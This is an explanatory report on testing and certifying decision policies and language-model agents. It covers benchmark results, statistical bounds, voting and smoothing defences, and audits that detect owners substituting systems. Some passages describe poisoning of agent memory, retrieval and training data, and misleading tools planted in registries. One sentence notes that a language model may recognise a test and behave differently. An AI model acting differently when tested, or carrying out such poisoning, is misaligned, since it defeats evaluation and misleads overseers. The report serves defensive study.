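*STOCKTAKE*, by Deb and Krishnan (2026), tests how language-model agents cope with single and combined shocks, using a fixed set of scenarios instead of a search. The agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions can go wrong: demand, the supplier, freight prices, the port, product quality and a shipping canal. Each week the agent reads imperfect signs of these conditions, writes down what it thinks is happening, and places an order. Sea freight costs $4 per unit and usually takes three weeks, air freight costs $15, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

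The researchers chose 50 scenarios. Twelve contain short, separate shocks, 15 contain a long period of port congestion that overlaps with higher demand, and 23 contain at least three shocks at once. An agent's orders don't affect the hidden conditions, so every agent faces the same shocks, but an agent's earlier orders still affect how much stock it has when a shock arrives.

Two reference policies provide a scale. The lower one always orders up to the same stock level and ignores all warning signs. The upper one receives the same observations as the agent, calculates the probability of each hidden condition, and picks the action with the lowest expected cost from a short list. The skill score is

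$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{lower}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{lower}} - C_{\text{upper}}}$$

where $C$ is the total cost. In one scenario the lower policy spent $9,101, the upper one $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives a skill of 0.26. The upper policy knows the true probabilities that govern the simulation, whereas the agents receive only a description in words, so the comparison isn't quite equal.

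Deb and Krishnan ran four models once on each scenario, finishing in July 2026. The table gives the share of shocks each model mentioned in its explanations, followed by its mean skill.

| Model | Shocks noticed | Separate shocks | Long congestion | Combined shocks | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
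| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.14 | −0.24 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.62 | −0.68 | 0.24 | −0.23 |

The models detected nearly the same share of shocks, usually within a week, but two of them spent more on average than a policy that ignored every warning. In one scenario, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a two-week canal closure but bought so much protection that the costs continued after the canal reopened. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake. It recognised the port congestion but stopped ordering by sea because it counted the delayed units as available stock. A test that only checked the models' explanations would have missed both failures.

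Three of the four models had their highest skill under combined shocks, but this doesn't mean combined shocks were easier or cheaper. Skill is the share of the gap between the two reference policies that an agent closes, and that gap varies between scenarios. The three groups also contain different shocks. To measure the effect of combining two shocks, a tester would have to run the same scenario with neither shock, each one alone, and both together.

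Each result comes from a single run in one simulated business, so small differences between the models may be due to chance. The gap between noticing a problem and responding well is more convincing, because it appears across 200 runs.

### What an empty search is worth

If a search finds no failure, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. Lee and colleagues say this about the encounters where they found no near collision. Telling which is true would require a proof that covers the whole space.

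How much an empty search should reassure a lender depends on how often the search finds a failure that exists. Suppose the lender initially thinks there is a 30% chance that some set of up to three removals flips a decision it shouldn't. If the search would find such a set 80% of the time, an empty result lowers the probability to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7} \approx 8\%$$

If a red-team search would find an existing fault only 25% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability of a fault from about 30% to about 24%. Testers can estimate the detection rate by planting faults, but the estimate applies only to similar faults.

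A policy that passes the most severe test can still fail a milder one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that eight autopilots behaved too inconsistently to rule this out. A lending policy might refer an application to a person when the credit report is missing, but approve it when only half the report is missing, because the remaining half looks complete. A search therefore has to include partial changes as well as extreme ones.

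### Whether a found failure is plausible

With enough freedom, a search can make almost any system fail. Many of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found required very unusual flying, such as a pilot first steering against the system's advice and then following it. The simulator also left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so some of these failures were even less likely than the simulator calculated.

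One failure was important despite being rare, because it could reveal a design fault that might also cause failures in more ordinary conditions. In some encounters between three aircraft, all three received conflicting messages about who should climb and who should descend, and the system told them to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

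The probabilities need to come from evidence about real failures. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that simulation testers generally choose the scenario settings themselves, without drawing directly on crash records. In the ship study, the penalty for abrupt turns makes the courses look smoother, but it doesn't estimate how often real ships follow such courses.

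A lender can use its records of past outages to estimate how often two inputs will be missing together. Suppose income records are missing from 1% of applications and bank-account flow from 2%. If the two fail independently, both will be missing from about 20 in every 100,000 applications. If both come through the same provider, that number could be as high as 1,000. The lender should count how often they failed together instead of multiplying the separate rates. Outage records are a poor guide when an applicant could cause the gap on purpose by leaving out an unfavourable document.

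Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the likelihood of every other one. This holds only if the search found the most likely failure, and they acknowledge that the search can get stuck on a less likely one. The limit also applies to each failure separately, not to all of them combined. A thousand different failures with a probability of one in a million each would together have a probability of about one in a thousand.

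### Why repairs use up the test set

Once developers fix the failures a search found, those cases are no longer good evidence about the policy. Suppose 50 sets of removals wrongly flip a decision and a search finds 10 of them. If the developers add a rule for each of the 10, the policy will pass all the old tests but still fail on the other 40 sets.

Reusing the old search program can be just as misleading. Sitorus and colleagues trained a program to cause collisions against software that avoids them by turning right, then used it on a version that turns left. Its success rate fell from 68% to 19%. After further training on both versions, the program caused collisions in 55% of situations, so much of the apparent improvement in safety came from using a search that hadn't adapted to the new version.

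The tester should therefore run a new search after each repair and withhold some of the original failures from the developers, to check whether the repair works beyond the examples they saw. *ProbeAgent* (2026) automates a related step for language-model agents. It proposes a cause for each failure, then creates new tasks that keep the suspected cause but change the context, and checks whether the agent repeats the mistake. It collected 1,244 explained failures from 22 agent configurations. A lender could do the same by taking an application that the policy wrongly approved without proof of income and creating others that also lack it but have different applicants and other documents.

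A repair can also introduce new failures. Lee and colleagues searched for these by running two systems side by side and rewarding the search when one failed and the other didn't. Starting from 2,700 encounters, they found 10 in which ACAS X could end in a near collision that the older system, TCAS, avoided, and 22 in which the reverse was true. ACAS X was safer overall, but to reduce unnecessary alerts it gave some warnings later, and this delay sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending fast.

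## From passed tests to a guarantee

A protocol certificate, such as those of Cenacchi and colleagues, becomes a formal guarantee only with an assumption that connects the tested changes to the untested ones. A tester can draw tests at random and calculate a limit on the flip rate, or check every change in a finite set. A developer can replace the policy with one that decides each case by a vote over randomly ablated copies of it. For inputs that vary continuously, such as income, a mathematical proof can cover every value in a range.

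### Clean tests on a random sample

Suppose a policy's true flip rate is $p$. If the tests are independent, the chance that $n$ of them show no flip is $(1-p)^n$. With a flip rate of 5%, this chance drops below 5% at 59 tests. After 59 clean tests, a lender can therefore state with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below 5%. In general, the upper limit is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is close to $3/n$.

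| Clean tests | Upper limit on the flip rate |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The Clopper–Pearson method gives exact limits on the flip rate for any number of flips, and the formula above is its simplest case, with no flips. To show that the rate is below 5%, the tester needs 93 tests if one flips and 124 if two do. The tester has to fix the number of tests in advance, because anyone who starts again after each flip will eventually get 59 clean tests in a row.

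*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson method to bound the chance that a language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. It calculates a lower and an upper limit together and divides the permitted error between them, so 59 clean tests give an upper limit of 6.1%, and a limit of 5% takes 72. A lender that only needs an upper limit on the flip rate doesn't have to divide the error, so 59 clean tests are enough for a limit of 5%.

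Relying on failure-free tests alone is impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite the aviation requirement that flight controls fail at most once in a billion working hours. Demonstrating this would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. They propose RoMA, a method that needs far fewer tests. It changes an input at random many times and each time records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores and calculates how often one would exceed a set threshold, even if none did in the tests.

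This saving depends on the normal distribution being accurate for extreme scores, few of which appear in a small sample. On networks small enough for an exact calculation, RoMA's estimates differed from the true probabilities by less than 1%. But Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normality assumption doesn't always hold, for example when a language model's input contains random typing errors. RoMA also measures failures under random changes, not deliberate attacks.

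### What the sample represents

Tests that reuse the same applicants may not be independent. Suppose a tester picks 10 applicants and makes 100 changes to each application. If every change flips the policy's decision for 5% of applicants and no change flips it for the rest, there is a 60% chance that none of the 10 is in the affected group and all 1,000 tests pass. The tester should draw a new applicant for each test, or count applicants instead of tests.

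The limit also applies only to the mixture of cases and changes from which the tester drew. The flip rate can be below 1% over all applicants and still be 100% in a group that makes up 0.5% of them. The formula doesn't apply to an adaptive search that found nothing, because the search didn't draw its tests at random. *Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language models, includes the distribution in the claim itself, for example that responses are safe with a probability of at least 0.99 over a stated distribution of prompts designed to provoke harm.

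Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) show in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* that the choice of distribution can determine the result. They tested language-model agents that choose software tools from a registry that outsiders can add to. In each of ten rounds, a generator placed five misleading tools in a pool of 300. A trial counted as a success only if the agent chose a suitable tool in every round. After 1,000 trials, they could state with 95% confidence that the success rate was at most about 20% under the two most damaging kinds of additions. This certificate gives an upper bound on the agent's performance, whereas a lender would usually want a lower bound on its policy's performance.

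The figure is low partly because the agent had to succeed ten times in a row. An agent that chose well 85% of the time would have about a 20% chance of choosing well in all ten independent rounds. The figure is also low because the generator used the agent's previous choice to write the next tools. According to Yeon and colleagues, a generator that ignored those choices would have given a limit close to the agent's performance without any added tools. The same formula and number of trials could therefore give the same agent two very different certificates, depending on the generator.

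Strict limits also require large samples. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies models that answer a question only when their stated confidence is high enough. The paper's procedure certified three combinations of model and question set at a maximum error rate of 20%, but none at 10%. One of the three, Qwen2.5-14B on science questions, got only 8.1% of its test answers wrong, but there were too few cases to rule out a true error rate above 10%.

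In the same study, the error rate exceeded its limit when the distribution of questions changed. The researchers chose a confidence threshold for Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, with a maximum error rate of 20%. When they applied it to questions that invite common misconceptions, the error rate was 30.8%. A lender that certifies its policy on last year's applicants takes the same risk if this year's applicants are different.

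### Checking every change in a finite set

If the set of possible changes is small, the tester can try all of them. With 20 input groups, there are 20 single removals and 190 pairs. If a deterministic policy still approves an applicant after each of these 210 removals, no removal of one or two groups can reverse her approval, and this conclusion has no probability of error. It covers only that applicant, that version of the policy and the chosen baseline values. A tester can also try every rotation of a list, but the result doesn't cover the list's other orders.

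For the toy lending policy, a tester can check every possible applicant. To prove that the lender never approves a loan without a favourable proof of income, the tester sets income records and bank-account flow to unfavourable and tries all eight combinations of the other three inputs. The highest score is 35 points, so the lender refuses every time.

A real lender has too many possible applicants to check them all, but it can test a random sample exhaustively. Suppose it draws 299 applicants at random from those the policy approves and tries all 210 removals on each, which takes 63,089 runs including the unchanged applications. If no decision flips, the lender can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of approved applicants would lose their loan after some removal of one or two groups. Trying only one random removal per applicant would support a much weaker claim, because even if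 removing a particular pair of groups would flip an applicant's decision, a single random removal would usually miss that pair.

Exact methods also exist for neural networks with continuous inputs. The Exact Count algorithm, which Levy and Perl describe, divides the range of inputs into smaller and smaller regions until it can determine the network's answer in each one. It took hours on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger ones, which are still far smaller than modern language models with billions of parameters.

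For a language model, examining only some of the possible answers can be enough to set limits on the chance of an acceptable one. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a tester has found acceptable answers with a combined probability of 70% and unacceptable ones with a combined probability of 5%. The chance of an acceptable answer must then be between 70% and 95%, whatever the remaining answers contain. *BEAVER* (2025) uses this approach to calculate limits for five models on three safety tasks. Nazeri and colleagues calculate only a lower limit on the chance of harm, by steering the search towards harmful answers and adding up their probabilities. Their result can prove that a model is dangerous on a given prompt but not that it is safe. Both methods require access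 to the model's probabilities, which sellers of commercial models may not provide.

### Voting on randomly ablated copies

Checking every possible change soon takes too long, and testing a random sample gives no protection against someone who deliberately picks the worst one. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, deal with both problems by replacing the policy with a voted policy, which keeps $k$ of the $d$ inputs at random, hides the others, and runs the original policy on what is left. It repeats this for many random selections and returns the majority decision. They developed the method for images in which an attacker alters a few pixels, but it works for any list of inputs.

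Suppose somebody corrupts $r$ of the inputs by replacing them with any values they like. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to choose which inputs to keep, and $\binom{d-r}{k}$ of them avoid every corrupted input. The chance that a random selection includes at least one corrupted input is therefore

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-r}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

If a selection includes no corrupted input, the original policy receives exactly the same information as before, so it makes the same decision. Only a share $\Delta$ of the votes can change. If a share $p$ of the selections led to approval before the corruption, at least $p - \Delta$ will do so afterwards. Approval is certain to keep its majority when

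$$p - \Delta > 0.5$$

If the policy keeps three of 20 inputs, there are 1,140 possible selections. If two inputs are corrupt, 816 selections contain neither, so $\Delta$ is 0.284 and the approval needs more than 78.4% of the votes. With three corrupt inputs, $\Delta$ is 0.404 and the required share is 90.4%. With four, 580 selections contain at least one corrupt input and $\Delta$ is 0.509, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough. Four corrupt inputs might still leave the decision unchanged, but this argument can't prove it.

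The table gives the share of votes that must be exceeded for other values of $k$.

| Inputs kept out of 20 | 1 corrupt | 2 corrupt | 3 corrupt | 4 corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| 3 | 65% | 78.4% | 90.4% | No guarantee |
| 5 | 75% | 94.7% | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 10 | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Keeping fewer inputs limits the damage from corruption but gives the original policy less information for each vote. In the toy lending policy, no single input earns the 40 points needed for a loan, so a voted policy that kept one input at a time would refuse everybody. Those refusals would be guaranteed against two corrupt inputs. If the voted policy kept three of the five inputs at a time, nine of the ten possible selections would lead to approval for the example applicant, but any one corrupt input would appear in six of the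 ten, so there would be no guarantee. Yet a tester who tries all five inputs can confirm that the original policy approves her whichever single one becomes unfavourable, so for a policy with so few inputs, exhaustive checking proves more than voting does.

With 20 inputs, the lender can run all 1,140 selections and calculate the vote exactly. An image with 784 pixels has far too many selections to run, so Levine and Feizi use 1,000 random selections to identify the leading answer and another 10,000 to calculate a lower limit on its share. This limit must exceed the required share. If 81 of 100 random selections lead to approval, the 95% lower limit is about 73%, which isn't enough to protect against two corrupt inputs in the example. If 810 of 1,000 do, the limit is about 78.8%, which is just enough. The voted policy also uses random selections each time it decides a case, so it can occasionally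 return an answer that isn't the true majority, or abstain when the vote is too close.

### The price of the vote

Levine and Feizi measured how much accuracy their method loses on three sets of images. The median guarantee in this table is the number of altered pixels at which the voted policy provably still gives the right answer on at least half of the images.

| Images | Pixels kept | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with voting | Median guarantee |
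|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

The loss of accuracy was small for digits, which people can often recognise from a few dots, and about 15 percentage points for photographs. The researchers had trained their models on ablated images, so a lender that used an existing model trained on complete applications would probably lose more accuracy.

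The voted policy can also withstand much larger changes in practice than the guarantee covers. On the digits, an attack program had to alter a median of 31 pixels to succeed, while the proven figure was 8. A better attack might need fewer than 31, but none can succeed within the proven limit, apart from the proof's stated error probability.

The proof covers only the voted policy. Suppose a lender's original policy approves every application except complete ones that name a particular employer. When it receives three inputs at a time, it never sees a complete application, so every vote is for approval and the guarantee covers three corrupt inputs. But changing the employer's name in a complete application can flip the original policy's decision. To benefit from the guarantee, the lender has to use the voted policy for its decisions, which takes 1,140 runs for each applicant.

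The voted policy should keep or hide whole groups of inputs, because a faulty credit report that supplies eight of the 20 inputs would corrupt more inputs than the guarantee covers.

A guarantee against corruption can contradict a sensitivity claim. If the voted policy's approval of an applicant withstands any two corrupt inputs, it also withstands the loss of both her income records and her bank-account flow. A lender that promises never to approve a loan without proof of income can't keep that promise if the guarantee covers that pair of inputs.

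### Votes by language models and agents

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts random ablation to text. The method hides some of the words, fills the gaps with similar ones, and takes a vote among the answers that ChatGPT-3.5, now several generations old, gives to 1,000 such versions. The paper reports that, at 95% confidence, the resulting answers withstand an average of 1.58 substituted words in film reviews, 3.51 in news articles and 1.16 in mathematics problems.

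These figures are better read as estimates than as formal guarantees. The formula for $\Delta$ requires that a hidden word have no influence on the version that hides it, but the method replaces the word with a synonym. If an attacker changes the word, the synonym may change too. Wang and colleagues also multiply $\Delta$ by a "recovery factor" between 0 and 1, which reduces the number of votes needed. A proof would require this factor to be valid for every possible substitution. Finally, the guarantee applies to the text after a language model has shortened it to its most important words. An attacker would edit the full text, which might affect which words remain.

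Random ablation can also protect the stored memory of an AI agent, in which a malicious user may plant false entries. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, tested this with an assistant that answers questions about company rules, such as how much an employee may spend without approval. The software finds 20 relevant entries, draws five at random for the model to use, and repeats this for five answers. If one of the 20 entries is false, each draw includes it 25% of the time. A false answer that needs at least three of the five votes will win with a probability of at most

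$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\, 0.25^i \, 0.75^{5-i} \approx 10.4\%$$

The limit is 40.2% with two false entries and 68.4% with three. It applies to a single vote of five answers, whereas Levine and Feizi's guarantee applies to the majority over all possible selections.

In 450 trials with one false entry, the assistant gave the false answer 8.0% of the time, which is consistent with the limit. Attacks on an unprotected assistant with a smaller memory had succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. The protection reduced the share of correct answers to ordinary questions from 90% to 85%. Another method, which checks the model's answers for consistency, let 3.8% of attacks succeed, but it has no proven limit for other attacks.

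Sharma's proof has two weaknesses. First, the software counts verdicts from a second language model, which labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither. A company with a reliable judge of this kind could discard the malicious answers without a vote, and it is unclear how well the vote would work where the judge can't recognise them. Second, with three possible verdicts, a malicious answer can tie for first place with only two of the five votes, and the formula leaves out this case.

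*PRA-RAG* (2026) draws random sets of three from eight retrieved documents, so one poisoned document appears in 37.5% of the sets. It combines numerical representations of the documents instead of counting votes, so the voting formula above doesn't apply directly.

Voting can also protect against corrupt training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes an agent that chooses among hundreds of software tools. The researchers divided 50,000 training examples into 500 separate parts and trained one version of the model on each, so an attacker who changes one example affects only one vote. The median choice of tool withstood changes to 249 examples, or 0.5% of the training data. The maximum for 500 votes is 250. Training and setup took under two hours on one graphics processor, but answering in real time would require several processors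 in parallel. The guarantee doesn't cover the data that the underlying model's developers trained it on.

### Changes of any size within a range

An attacker can either replace a document or leave it alone, but a number such as income can be wrong by any amount. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, provides guarantees for numeric inputs. It builds a voted policy, which adds random noise to the numbers, runs the original policy on many noisy copies, and returns the majority decision. A small change in the numbers before noise is added only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes.

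If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of the copies leads to approval, the approval withstands any change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose a lender adds noise with a standard deviation of \$200 to an applicant's monthly income, and 90% of the copies lead to approval. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, the voted policy will still approve her if the figure is wrong by up to about \$256.

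A policy with a simple cut-off shows where the formula comes from. If 90% of noisy incomes are above the cut-off, the true income must be 1.28 standard deviations, or \$256, above it. A fall of \$256 would bring the true income to the cut-off and tie the vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that no policy with the same vote can flip after a smaller change.

For several inputs, the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An error of \$200 in income and \$150 in rent therefore counts as \$250. Inputs in different units need a common scale, and the choice of scale determines which errors the guarantee covers. The number of samples also limits the guarantee. After 1,000 unanimous votes, the 95% lower confidence limit on $p$ is 99.7%, which gives a guarantee of about \$550. After 10,000 unanimous votes, the guarantee rises only to about \$686.

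Rotation is harder to certify. A lender may receive a payslip scanned at a 3-degree angle. The content is the same, but the rotation changes a large share of the pixels, so a guarantee against small pixel changes is of little use. DeepG, a method from 2019, calculates limits on the brightness of each pixel over a range of angles. A verification program then tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every picture within those limits. A successful proof certifies the original network, but the method requires access to the network's weights. The limits also include pictures that no rotation could produce, so the proof can fail even for a network that is stable under rotation.

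TSS, from 2021, certifies a voted network, which adds random noise to the pixels of many copies of the picture and returns the majority answer. The vote withstands only small pixel changes, so TSS rotates the picture to many closely spaced angles. At each angle, it calculates how large a pixel change the vote withstands and the most the pixels could change before the next angle. If the answer is the same at every tested angle and the vote withstands the largest possible change between them, the guarantee covers the whole range of angles.

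Policies that act repeatedly need a different proof, because an attacker can choose each false observation after seeing the results of the previous ones. Policy smoothing, another method from 2021, adds noise to every observation and limits the attacker's total change over the whole run. If the policy succeeds in a share $p$ of runs without an attack, then under any attack with a total size of $B$ it succeeds with a probability of at least

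$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose a bank reviews overdraft limits every month and adds noise with a standard deviation of \$200 to each customer's income. If 90% of customers get through the year without a wrongful cut, errors with a total size of \$200 can reduce this to 61% at worst. The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so it allows one error of \$200 or an error of about \$58 in each of the 12 months. CROP, also from 2021, offers a guarantee for the action in each situation as well as a lower limit on the total reward. Both methods certify a modified policy, and both need many complete runs to estimate how it performs without an attack. A bank would need a simulator for these runs, so the guarantee would depend on how realistic the simulator is.

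Researchers have also begun to apply smoothing to groups of language-model agents. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies it to both the information that agents send each other and each agent's own decision.

### What passing a black-box audit implies

An outside auditor usually can't replace a company's policy with a voted one. In *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, Cen and Shah (2020) examine what the auditor can prove by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. The algorithm being audited selects the content of a user's feed, and a rule requires it to behave similarly for two users who differ only in, say, their political views.

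The auditor submits two hypothetical users and receives a feed of $m$ items for each. From each feed, the auditor estimates the parameters $\theta$ of a statistical model that could have produced it. The algorithm fails the audit if

$$(\hat{\theta} - \hat{\theta}')^\top I(\hat{\theta})\,(\hat{\theta} - \hat{\theta}') \geq \frac{2}{m}\,\chi^2_r(1-\epsilon)$$

Here $I$ is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one item reveals the parameters, and $r$ is the number of parameters. The auditor chooses $\epsilon$, the acceptable rate of false alarms, and $\chi^2_r(1-\epsilon)$ is the corresponding cut-off from the chi-squared distribution.

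The theorem assumes that the items are independent draws from a regular exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the normal distribution. As $m$ grows without limit, an algorithm that uses the same parameters for both users fails with probability at most $\epsilon$. With only one parameter, the chance of missing a real difference also approaches that of the best unbiased test with the same false-alarm rate.

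Cen and Shah conclude that passing the audit limits the effect on users' decisions, even though the auditor never observes those decisions. The algorithm can influence a user only through the feed, so if nobody can tell from the feeds that the inputs were different, the resulting decisions won't show it either. They call this decision robustness and describe the guarantee as approximate and asymptotic.

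But a pass doesn't show that the algorithm treats the two users alike. Suppose 50 of the 100 items in the first feed recommend vaccination, and the auditor accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%. The algorithm passes if the second feed contains between 37 and 63 such items. If the true shares of these items differ by 14 percentage points, the audit will miss the difference about half the time. With 10,000 items in each feed, it will miss a difference of about 1.4 points equally often.

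*Design & Governance of Data-Driven Algorithms* (Cen, 2023) presents the theorem in two forms: an algorithm that passes the audit is approximately decision-robust, and an auditor can be confident that an algorithm that fails is not. The formal theorem supports the second form more directly, because it limits false alarms for any number of parameters. The first form depends on how many real differences the audit misses, which the theorem settles only for a single parameter.

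The audit also gives platforms an incentive to vary their content. More variety lowers the Fisher information, which makes a difference between two feeds harder to detect. Cen and Shah regard this as a benefit, since users receive a wider range of views. However, a platform could also pass by adding variety without reducing the average difference between the feeds. A later paper, *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022), addresses the reliance on very long feeds with a theorem on how many samples an auditor needs.

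The table compares the methods. "Original" means the policy or algorithm as the company built it.

| Route | What it covers | What it assumes | System certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clean tests | The flip rate over a stated distribution | Independent draws from that distribution, and a number of tests fixed in advance | Original |
| Exhaustive checking | Every change in a finite set, for the cases tested | A deterministic policy and a complete list of changes | Original |
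| Random ablation | Any corruption of up to $r$ inputs | Random selections, and no influence from hidden inputs | Voted policy |
| Randomized smoothing | Any numerical change smaller than $R$ | Normally distributed noise and a sensible common scale | Voted policy |
| Certified image rotation | Every angle in a stated range | Software rotation that matches the real one | Original with DeepG, voted network with TSS |
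| Certified sequential policies | False observations up to a stated limit (for policy smoothing, on the total over a run) | A realistic simulator and an attacker who stays within the limit | Policy with added noise |
| Cen and Shah's audit | Detectable differences between the pairs of users tested | Long feeds, independent items and a suitable statistical model | Original |

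## Using the tests in an audit and wording the verdict

An outside auditor can run the same tests as the policy owner's staff, but only as far as the owner allows. The owner usually decides how many cases the auditor may submit, which version of the policy answers them, and whether those cases pass through the same software as real applications. Banks that buy their models have a similar problem. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank might not receive the code, data or methods behind a vendor's model, but validating the model is still part of sound practice.

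Suppose a lender allows 50 queries about one application with 20 input groups. The auditor can run the unchanged application, remove each group alone, and then test only 29 of the 190 pairs. If the auditor runs each version five times because the policy sometimes answers the same application differently, 50 queries cover only the unchanged application and nine changes. It makes sense to use those nine for changes named in a written claim, such as removing both proofs of income together.

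The owner also has an interest in the result, because a failed audit can lead to penalties or lost business. The owner may show the auditor a better-behaved system than the one its customers deal with, or improve the auditor's metric without reducing the harm the metric is meant to measure. A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently, even if nobody intended it to.

### Comparing the test interface with real decisions

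Researchers call it fairwashing when an owner makes an unfair system look fair. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues show that if the owner controls the only source of answers, an auditor can't detect that the owner has substituted a system that meets the fairness threshold. More queries don't help, because every answer comes from the substitute.

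Their Two-Source Audit Model adds a source that the owner doesn't control. For a lender, this could be the decision letters that applicants received. The auditor matches these decisions to answers from the test interface and counts the mismatches. Some will occur even if the lender is honest, because the two sources may record different details. The chance of a mismatch is

$$q = \gamma p + (1-\gamma)(1-p)$$

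where $p$ is the accuracy of the matching and $\gamma$ the share of answers that the owner altered. A mismatch occurs when an answer is altered and the matching is correct, or when the answer is genuine and the matching is wrong.

The researchers tested the method in a simulation with census data. To match the two sources, they guessed people's gender from their first names, with 94.2% accuracy. With 127 comparisons, an honest owner would produce about seven mismatches on average, and more than 12 only about 3% of the time. If the owner altered 32% of the answers, the formula predicts about 43 mismatches, so the auditor would almost certainly notice. Yet the researchers report a detection rate of only 70% for these settings and don't explain the difference. An auditor who uses the method should measure its detection rate with planted substitutions instead of relying on either figure.

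The comparisons also use some of the audit's queries. In the simulation, the 127 comparisons left 623 of the 750 queries for estimating fairness, which would make the estimate's standard error about 10% larger than if all 750 were used.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the check fails if the owner can influence the auditor's estimate of the matching accuracy, so that estimate has to come from outside sources. The owner must also be unable to tell the auditor from ordinary users. In lending, the letters would have to come from the same version of the policy as the test answers, because an update between the two would cause innocent mismatches.

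Even under these conditions, the check can miss small substitutions. If the owner altered 1% of the answers, the expected number of mismatches would rise only from 7.4 to 8.5, an increase too small to distinguish from chance with 127 comparisons. A match also doesn't show that the policy is fair. The model therefore has two separate verdicts, one on fairness and one on whether the owner showed the auditor the real system.

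### Metrics and test cases that are harder to prepare for

Auditors can make a metric harder to improve artificially by grouping equivalent versions of a case and scoring the whole group by its worst result. Suppose a lender accepts payslips in three formats that should count the same, and its policy wrongly refuses 2%, 3% or 9% of applicants depending on the format. If the auditor records 9% for all three, the score can improve only if the policy wrongly refuses fewer applicants who use the worst format.

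This score overstates the harm if few applicants use the worst format, and it doesn't change when results for the other two improve. It also covers only the formats listed as equivalent, so it doesn't cover a fourth if the lender later accepts one.

Keeping the test cases secret is another option. Manheim (2020) discusses it in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, whose examples come mostly from schools and workplaces. People can't prepare for a measure they don't know about, but secrecy wears off as they work out from the results what the test rewards. Officials may also leak the details, especially if they are judged by the same results. Manheim therefore considers secret measures most useful when they change after each use, as school exams do, though students who know the usual types of question still have an advantage.

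Choosing cases at random helps even if the owner knows some of them. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 cases, and the owner has seen 200 of them and made sure the policy passes those. The policy fails on 5% of the other 800. Testing only the 200 familiar cases would find no failures, but 60 cases drawn at random from all 1,000 have more than a 90% chance of including at least one. However, two lenders with the same policy may get different results, which they may consider unfair.

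Manheim also suggests diversification, or using several measures instead of one. This makes the overall result harder to inflate, unless the same trick works on every measure. An audit that tests name changes, reordering and missing documents through one unrepresentative interface has three measures with the same weakness.

Choosing measures after the owner has acted keeps the owner from preparing for them, but it can look arbitrary and create opportunities for corruption. To reduce this risk, Manheim proposes fixing a random procedure in advance and carrying it out at the end. An auditor could deposit the protocol and the rule for drawing cases with a third party, ask the lender to fix the version of its policy, and then draw the cases, so that the lender learns them too late to prepare. Publishing the cases afterwards lets others recompute the result, but the auditor then needs new ones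 for the next audit.

A published pass mark can become a target. Manheim gives the example of limits on airline crews' working hours, which airlines began to treat as a goal. A verdict should therefore give the measured flip rate and its uncertainty, as well as whether the policy passed.

### Testing by the person affected

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes letting people test decisions made about them. A refused loan applicant would have 30 days to request access to a test interface. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her application and see whether the result changed, but she would not have access to the model's code or training data. The organisation would have to run the tests on the version of the model that made the original decision. If it hadn't kept that version, the law would presume in the applicant's favour. A large change in the result would give her grounds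 for appeal, and the organisation would have to justify the difference.

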